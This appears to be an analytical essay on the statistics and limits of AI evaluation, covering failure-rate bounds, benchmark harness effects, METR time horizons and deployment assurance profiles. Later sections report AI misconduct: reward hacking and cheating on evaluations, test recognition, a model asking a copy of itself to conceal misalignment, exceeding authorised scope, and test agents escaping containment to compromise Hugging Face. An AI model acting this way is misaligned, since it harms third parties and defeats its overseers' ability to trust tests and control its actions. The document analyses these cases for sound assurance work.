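The firm can say that its agent's failure rate in the test was below about 1 per cent. To say it was below 1 in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 clean runs. The log check by Dai and colleagues flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. This supports the claim that its false-alarm rate is below about 3.5 per cent, but only if the 84 logs count as independent trials.

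The 95 per cent describes the method. A tester who always calculates her bound this way will set it below the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time. The figure does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this agent's rate is below 1 per cent, because that probability also depends on how plausible each possible rate was before the test.

A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the firm would need 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent. Even a clean result is consistent with a failure rate just below 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that sends 10,000 files a year would send nearly 100 of them without approval.

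### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the runs as independent trials of one unchanged system, on inputs drawn from the conditions of use. If the firm replaces the model or edits the agent's instructions after run 200, it has 200 clean runs of one system and 100 of another. The later runs alone support only the claim that the new system's failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Pooling all 300 assumes that the change made no difference to the failure rate.

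The choice of test inputs matters as much as their number. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the program receives in operation. Three hundred clean runs on polite requests would therefore support no claim about requests from people trying to get round the policy.

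The test must also detect failures when they occur. If the firm's checking program detects only 80 per cent of unapproved emails, 300 clean runs support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the rate of *detected* failures, so the true rate could be as high as 1.25 per cent.

### Thirty prompts, ten times each

Suppose the firm's 300 runs consist of 30 different prompts, each repeated ten times. If the agent handles a prompt correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add less information than new prompts would. Statisticians call such groups *clusters*. With m runs in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between runs in the same cluster, N runs are worth roughly

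n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here N is 300 and m is 10.

| Correlation within a prompt (ρ) | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

If each prompt always gives the same result, the firm has effectively run 30 tests, and the "300" in its report overstates its evidence tenfold. The two middle rows are approximate, but they show that even a modest correlation nearly doubles the bound. The same problem arises when different prompts share a template, a document or a type of task.

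The firm cannot estimate ρ from a clean series, because when no run fails, the results don't show which runs tend to fail together. It has to use an estimate from earlier tests that included failures, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count prompts rather than runs. With a budget of 300 runs, it would usually do better to write 300 prompts and run each once.

Published model evaluations have the same weakness. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, cites Miller (2024) on standard errors, the usual measure of how far a score might be off by chance. The standard error can be more than three times the figure that evaluators typically report once the calculation accounts for repeated sampling of the same question. Because a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent results, a threefold increase means that the evaluation has a ninth as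 much evidence as it appears to have. The library applies existing statistics to the table of per-question results that evaluation software already produces, and calculates intervals and significance tests from it.

The most common error bar is also unreliable on small samples. For a failure share f in n runs, it is f ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n). This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With no failures, f is 0 and the formula gives 0 ± 0, which shows no uncertainty even after only ten runs. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for fewer than a few hundred data points. For clustered questions, it proposes a Bayesian method that models how similar the results on related questions are.

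### Stopping after a good result

A tester who keeps running an agent until she has 300 clean runs in a row will eventually get them, however unreliable the agent is, unless it fails every time. At a true failure rate of 1.5 per cent, she would need about 6,100 runs on average, including about 90 failures. If she then reports only the last 300 runs, her claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent is false, even though every run in the report took place. The 5 per cent error rate holds only if she fixes the number of runs in advance, or at least reports every run.

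She may reply that she repaired the agent after each failure, so the earlier runs tested a different system. The reply has some merit, but it assumes that the repairs worked. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can introduce a new fault and may make the software worse by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

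The cautious alternative is to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report how many runs this requires under a rule that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997. The rule treats every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start, and the aim is a 99 per cent probability that the next 46 uses will all succeed. This takes 4,602 runs in total if none fail, 9,229 if one fails and 13,855 if two fail.

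### Three completions in ten attempts

Small samples are common where each run is expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

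The 95 per cent interval for 3 successes in 10 independent attempts runs from about 7 per cent to 65 per cent. At a success rate below 7 per cent, three or more completions would have had a probability under 2.5 per cent, and at a rate above 65 per cent so would three or fewer. (The zero-failure bound puts the whole 5 per cent on one side, because a clean series leaves only the upper limit in doubt.)

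The claim "Mythos Preview can complete the range" needs only one genuine completion under stated conditions, and AISI has three. More attempts could not make that claim false. "Mythos Preview usually completes it" means the success rate is above one half, so the whole interval should lie above 50 per cent. That would take nine completions in ten attempts. Sixty completions in 100 attempts would fall just short, because the interval would start at 49.7 per cent.

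A later version of the model completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The interval for that success rate runs from 26 to 88 per cent, so the evidence still does not support saying that this version "usually" succeeds. The two counts also do not establish that the later version is better at this task. If both versions were equally good and completed nine of the twenty attempts between them, a gap of three or more completions would appear about 37 per cent of the time.

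AISI also reports that the earlier version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. This average gives more information about partial progress than the number of completed attempts does, but ten attempts still don't amount to 320 independent trials. Steps within an attempt depend on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck at step 12 may never reach step 13.

Even the low end of the interval is alarming for a defender. If an attacker's model succeeds 7 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures out of ten would not show that a model cannot complete the range, because that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent.

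### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced the limits of clean test runs decades ago, because their systems must fail extremely rarely. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years, and one failure would be far too few for a reliable estimate.

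Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, examine two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as testers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

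The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours would almost never fail together if their failures were independent. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the failure rates that matter, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

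A system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly is an exception to their argument because it needs far less test time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They leave such systems aside because few real-time systems work that way. An approval gate or an emergency stop might fit this exception if testers can produce realistic demands fast enough.

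Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a Bayesian route, which begins with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts out ignorant, in a sense they define, and then sees t₀ hours without failure should give a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

to a further t hours without failure. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore even, and an even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion hours of testing. An observer can claim more only by believing more at the start. Under one simple form of prior belief, somebody who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million must have expected 999,000 before the test began.

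Readers have often taken Littlewood and Strigini to say that there is a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In their short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reject this reading. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests make it more important to resolve doubts about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right.

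### Starting from a stated belief

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how the developers worked or how similar software has performed. But she can seldom justify a complete prior, which would assign a probability to every possible range of failure rates. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, she specifies only the part of the prior she can defend, and the method fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

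In an example by Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor is 75 per cent confident, before testing, that a safety system's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. She wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Call her prior confidence θ, the stricter figure ε and the claimed bound b. The least favourable completion of her belief puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst value it allows, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the claim is false but clean runs are as likely as possible. After n independent clean runs, her confidence in the claim is then at least

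θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With θ at 75 per cent, this reaches 95 per cent after about 20,500 clean runs, compared with the 30,000 that the zero-failure bound requires. With θ at 50 per cent, she would need about 32,700 runs, and at 10 per cent about 57,000. If she had started out 95 per cent confident, she would have needed none. The method shows how much the conclusion depends on the assessor's initial confidence and how much on the tests, and a reader who disagrees with her 75 per cent can redo the calculation with a different figure.

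This only partly addresses the classic limits. An assessor who wants to claim a failure rate of one in a billion, and is already 75 per cent confident that the rate is ten times lower than that, still needs about two billion clean runs. Salako and Muhammad concede that claims of this kind require prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

In their calculations, the assessor in the earlier example needs 4,602 clean runs if she treats every failure rate as equally likely. If she is more cautious and keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, she needs 46,861 runs to cover the worst case consistent with them. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the prior that she may never have had grounds for.

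In Salako and Zhao's most surprising result, further clean runs at first raise and eventually lower the confidence of an assessor who is not quite sure that the runs are independent. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the runs are independent. The probability of 100,000 clean runs in a row is then 37 per cent, and it falls as the series gets longer. Now suppose instead that the system is worse than the claim allows, but that one success guarantees the next, perhaps because the tests are all easy or the checking program misses failures. Once the first run succeeds, a clean series of any length is almost certain. Longer clean series therefore favour the second explanation more strongly.

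The decline does not occur if the assessor thinks the software may be free of faults, but her confidence is then limited. If she assigns a probability of 70 per cent to the software being fault-free and 10 per cent to the runs being correlated, her worst-case confidence never rises above 87.5 per cent. To go higher, she needs another kind of evidence, such as a test of whether the checking program finds planted failures.

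### Forecasting failures that the test did not reach

A developer who tests a model on a thousand queries may release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at the larger scale by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A language model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that draws a refusal in testing may draw a harmful answer once in 500 attempts. The researchers call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, and it can be well above zero even for a query that has never produced a harmful answer.

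A behaviour that is very unlikely on any single query can still be likely to occur at least once over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the worst queries in the test set. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the score of the worst query in n rises linearly with log n. They therefore fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

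In the main experiments, they had a model write queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give specific harmful answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, the share was 72 per cent. The average error across these forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the queries instead of the worst ten.

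Most of these figures concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation to work out. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The models are now old, and most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the models.

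The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks that assumption, and adding more test queries from the old source doesn't fix the problem. The largest deployment in the experiments was also at most a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries goes well beyond the range where anyone checked the forecasts.

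The method gives no margin of error, which Jones and colleagues leave to later work, so a developer can report its forecast as an estimate but not as an upper bound. The zero-failure bound has a stated error rate, but it allows for many more harmful answers than the forecast. If 900 independent queries produced no harmful answer, a developer could claim a rate "below about 0.33 per cent", which would allow about 300 harmful answers in 90,000 queries.

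## From the tested system to the deployed one

The bound from 300 clean runs applies to the agent the firm tested, but the firm's clients rely on the agent it runs today, whose model, tools and settings may have changed. To apply the bound to today's agent, the firm must assume that the two systems are alike in every respect that matters, that the test measured the property named in the claim, and that the agent behaves the same way outside a test. The calculation of sampling error doesn't account for any of these assumptions, and if one is false, the result can change by far more than the sampling error.

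### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The two scores come from different harnesses, as ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

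The Standard harness works the same way for every vendor's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
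|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A report that identifies the tested system only as "GPT-6 Astra" therefore omits the harness, which affected the score most.

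Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare vendors under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with its provider's own features. The adapter score is more useful to a firm that will run Astra with those features, and the Standard score is more useful to a firm with a simple harness of its own. But a score from one should not be compared with a score from the other. The comparison that spread at the launch, and that The Next Web itself published, did this when it set Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

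Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence to about this model. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it considers them far simpler than the real world.

Safeguards are part of the tested system too. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark of long professional tasks in eleven fields, on which the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 per cent and Astra came third. According to a Turkish news report, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the benchmark's makers think safety filters lowered both models' scores, and Astra moves into first place if they leave out the three fields where the filters intervened.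 The lower score is the relevant one for a customer who will use the filtered product, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do for somebody who had removed the filters.

### Abilities that a test did not bring out

Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puzzled OpenAI. In July 2026, its researchers ran the benchmark again with two settings switched on, one to retain reasoning and one to condense long conversations. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels. The leaderboard was accurate, but it did not prove that Sol couldn't play the game.

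*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A single genuine success establishes that the model has an ability, while a failure shows only that the prompts, tools and budgets used didn't produce it. "The model cannot do this" is a claim about every set-up anyone might try, so one success with a better set-up can refute it.

Good elicitation makes the claim more plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The evaluators first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and check whether it had enough computing budget. Keeping the sets apart stops them from tuning the harness to the tasks that count.

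Another useful check is whether the score still rises at higher effort settings. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 54.8 to 59.3 to 62.7 per cent over the top three settings. Even without the adapter's results, those figures gave no reason to treat 62.7 per cent as the limit of its ability.

Evaluators often have little time. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and used five tasks to test its capabilities. According to its summary, METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and states that it did not verify compliance with any of Anthropic's safety thresholds or assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. The summary therefore does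 not support a customer's claim that METR found the model safe.

### Readings beyond the instrument's range

METR is best known for its *time horizon*, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results on more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. If t is the time a person needs, the model's estimated chance of success is

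p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon.

METR reports only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours. The suite has too few tasks that take people longer than that, so the upper end of the curve rests on little data, and a few results can change h substantially. METR, quoted in The Decoder, calls such measurements "unstable and less meaningful" than those in ranges with better coverage. It believes the suite could still show that a model is much more capable, but could not support precise comparisons or extrapolations. The evidence therefore supports a claim of "at least 16 hours", but not one of "20 hours" or a growth rate calculated from that figure.

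Even a precise horizon would be weak evidence about a particular deployment. The hours measure how difficult a task is for somebody new to the project, not how long an agent can work unattended. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm can't tell from the horizon which of these groups its own work falls into.

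The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires operating a computer by sight. If that ratio held, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 10 to 24 minutes for such work. METR also found that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

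In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design a new evaluation of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that, like designing an evaluation, has no answer that a program can check.

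Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter time horizons on real work, and slower growth, than METR's chart suggests. If he is right, people who used the chart to forecast real research work were mistaken. But the chart could still accurately record performance on METR's tasks, which METR describes as much "cleaner" than real work.

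### Three horizons from one set of runs

METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

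In its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) gives three estimates of the horizon, based on three ways of treating these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, by METR's usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. Counting the cheating as success makes the estimate from the same runs about 24 times as high.

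The choice of rule should depend on the claim. Counting cheating as failure suits a claim about finishing work within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as success measures how often the model can obtain a passing mark. That figure is of little use to a customer who wants working software, but it might be useful to someone worried about agents that break out of their limits. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

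METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but a reader should not cite it as a result of the time-horizon test. METR also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

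### What a score stands for

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property people have in mind when they cite its score. Automated tests of code, for example, stand in for whether maintainers would accept the code, and the study Solozobov cites shows how far the two can differ. The US standards institute NIST makes the general point in AI 200-2, an August 2026 draft on evaluating AI systems: benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets" (quoted in Zhao and colleagues' chapter on auditable claims).

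Their example comes from a benchmark with the same lead author. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, score programs that audit AI agents. One part of the benchmark is about *over-privilege*, which means that an agent's configuration gives it capabilities its task doesn't need. It covers 1,187 configurations from six sources. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of flagged capabilities that are really excess, and the recall R is the share of excess capabilities that the program flags. A scanner that combines five rules has an F1 of 0.654.

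This number means little without a baseline. A rule that flags every capability has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share π of capabilities that are excess. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.601 on this data, so π is about 43 per cent. The scanner has a recall of 91 per cent, so its precision works out at about 51 per cent, and nearly half of its warnings are false.

The pooled score also hides large differences between sources.

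| Source | Basis of the labels | Flag everything | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Judgements by language models | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| crewai | Judgements by language models | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| sweagent | Capabilities that went unused in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| mcp | Judgements by language models | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| synthetic | Excess capabilities that the researchers added | 0.763 | 0.842 |
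| injecagent | Relabelled capability lists | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| All six | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

On two sources, the scanner did slightly worse than flagging everything would have. It scored best on injecagent, where the capability a task needs is always listed first. A rule that uses only position, and ignores names and permissions, gets a perfect score there, finding all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms.

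The other labels also have weaknesses. An agent may need a capability that it didn't use in one recorded run, as the CatchBench team concedes about sweagent. Where language models supplied the labels, a capability counted as excess only if two models agreed. Either model would have perfect recall if tested as an auditor, because it had already flagged every capability labelled excess. The team therefore used a third model as the judge in its comparison.

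A vendor of this scanner could claim a pooled F1 of 0.654 on these configurations, compared with 0.601 for flagging everything, and report that F1 ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 by source. To claim that "our scanner catches over-privilege," the vendor would need evidence from configurations like the customer's.

### Models that recognise a test

While testing Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave differently in each, so its test results may not predict its behavior in real use.

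Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of the runs. Let its failure rate be q_T when it recognises the test and q_R when it takes the situation to be real. The failure rate in the test as a whole is then

p = a·q_T + (1 − a)·q_R.

Since q_T can't be negative, q_R is at most p/(1 − a). If the firm's 300 runs limit p to 1 per cent, but the model recognises nine tests in ten, its failure rate in real use could still be 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, the runs set no limit on q_R at all. The share a is also hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it.

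Sol's bad behaviour was fairly open, and METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and reported it. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI disclosed, Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. The lemma about identical records applies here too, because a model that behaves well and one that hides its misbehaviour can produce the same test results. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell the two apart, which the usual evaluation before release does not provide.

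After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in production, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra in 0 per cent. This is good evidence that the two models behave differently in the test. Astra may be better at respecting limits, or better at recognising this kind of test. The results are consistent with both explanations, but they are not evidence that Astra recognised the test.

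### A claim about one deployment

Since so much depends on the set-up, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose to make claims about individual deployments and not about models or products. Their working draft, written partly by staff of the industry body MLCommons, defines a deployment by its model version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and date. The claim is that the agent functions reliably within its *operating boundary*, which for a deployment D is

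S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

Here T is the degree of autonomy, O is the domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and C is the *control envelope*, the safeguards around the agent. The firm with the document agent might fill in these parts as follows.

| Part | Entry for the document agent | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves each material action after seeing what it will affect | An approval log that shows people accepting everything by reflex |
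| Domain | Documents from one matter folder, for outside counsel | The agent continues with a request that falls outside this work |
| Actions | May read, draft and email files; may not move funds or change permissions | Credentials that allow a prohibited action, even if the agent never uses them |
| Control envelope | Grants from the authorization server, a mail gateway, and a log of every tool call | A documented control that is missing from the running system |

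The first row goes beyond the March audit, which used a valid grant to determine whether a person had approved an email. Suppose Alvarez approves forty emails in two seconds each and never edits or rejects one. All forty may comply with P-7, but Hsu and colleagues would still move the agent to a higher autonomy tier, whatever its settings, because in practice nobody is reviewing its work. They also suggest occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch, which can expose approval that is only a formality.

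A Profile, as Hsu and colleagues call the resulting document, has one of three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does so. Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the headline is the lowest:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C).

If an outside firm has tested the actions and controls but only paperwork supports the autonomy tier, the whole Profile is at Level 1, because the part with the weakest evidence determines the Profile's level.

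The word "reliably" is the weak point of the scheme. It doesn't specify a failure rate, and it appears in the claim even at Level 1, where nobody has run the agent. Hsu and colleagues allow a much narrower conclusion at Level 2, "No critical control failure under the conditions we tested". They leave open how often to repeat a test, and how to keep tests trustworthy when agents can recognise them. They haven't yet tried the scheme on real deployments, so a reader should rely on the stated level and the test results more than on the headline claim.

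### When an update ends the claim

A Profile includes an expiry date and a list of changes that void it sooner. Suppose the firm issues a one-month Profile on 1 May after 300 clean runs, each on a different prompt. On 10 May the vendor replaces the model behind the agent.

The 300 test runs cover only the old version, and nobody has tested the agent that the firm now uses. If the firm repeats 60 of the prompts without a failure, the upper bound on the new failure rate is 4.9 per cent. Bringing that bound back to 1 per cent will take about 240 more runs without a failure. The firm should suspend the Profile until it has retested the agent.

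The update does not affect a claim that every email the agent sent in May met P-7. That claim is about past events, and the gateway's and server's logs can show whether it is true, whichever model wrote the emails. But a prediction about how the agent will behave no longer applies once the agent changes.

Now suppose the model stays the same, but on 20 May an administrator gives the agent a file-sharing tool that can create public links. The agent couldn't create public links in any of the 300 tests. A link doesn't pass through the mail gateway, so the firm's independent record doesn't cover it either. An agent that never emails an unapproved file could still publish one. The list of permitted actions and the control envelope are both out of date, and the firm has to test the agent again with the new tool. A tool that only reads a calendar might need less retesting. Hsu and colleagues list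 which changes require a full evaluation as an open research question.

One update to a shared platform can void claims about many agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its platform, Eliza. Under the proposal, such a platform would have a Profile that limits what any agent built on the platform can do. A material change to the platform would void that Profile and every agent Profile that relies on it.

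These rules work only if the firm knows about the change. If a vendor alters a model without changing its name, comparing version labels will not reveal the change. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter alternative in which a Profile lapses after a fixed number of days unless the firm renews it with fresh evidence. They also cite a NIST report, AI 800-4, on how difficult it is to detect gradual changes in a deployed system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents assessments designed for use at several points in a system's life.

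Official templates don't yet record all the details such a check needs. NIST's July 2026 draft on documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, according to Zhao and colleagues. It has no defined field for an approval gate or for the rules that decide whether an agent's proposed action takes effect. A firm could therefore fill in the model template correctly and still leave out the file-sharing tool it added on 20 May. AI 300-1 is an initial public draft, as is AI 200-2, and Zhao has asked NIST to add such a field.

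## Case reports of claims that events contradicted

A firm's documents may describe a control that its running system lacks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found this in environments where they test their models' hacking ability. Both companies had assumed that the models could not reach the internet from these environments, but models at both did, and broke into other organisations' systems.

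### OpenAI's isolated environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, so it was relying on the test environment to contain the models. In its first statement about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment", with network access limited to an in-house server that supplies software packages. In the same statement, it disclosed that models had got out through that server and broken into Hugging Face.

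The phrase "highly isolated" described the design. OpenAI explains in its August technical report that each run had its own container, a closed-off software environment, and that the package server was there so containers would not need to contact the public internet. But many runs shared a login for that server, so even the design did not fully separate the agents from one another.

OpenAI already had other evidence. The table lists what its staff or systems had recorded by each date and the strongest claim about isolation those records would have supported.

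| Date | What OpenAI had on record | Strongest permissible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | The configuration | We have given these containers no direct internet connection, and they share a package server. |
| About 26 May | An internal team's observation of an agent using an improvised message board, and of forbidden internet access | Agents in some training runs have got past our network rules. |
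| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the package server to exchange messages and probe the network | Agents in this evaluation can communicate and reach beyond their containers. |
| 5 July | Signs of an administrator-level break-in on the package server | Agents have taken over the server that we allowed them to use. |
| 7 July | Fixes for the flaws found so far | We have closed the routes we know of. |

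On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents began getting out through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

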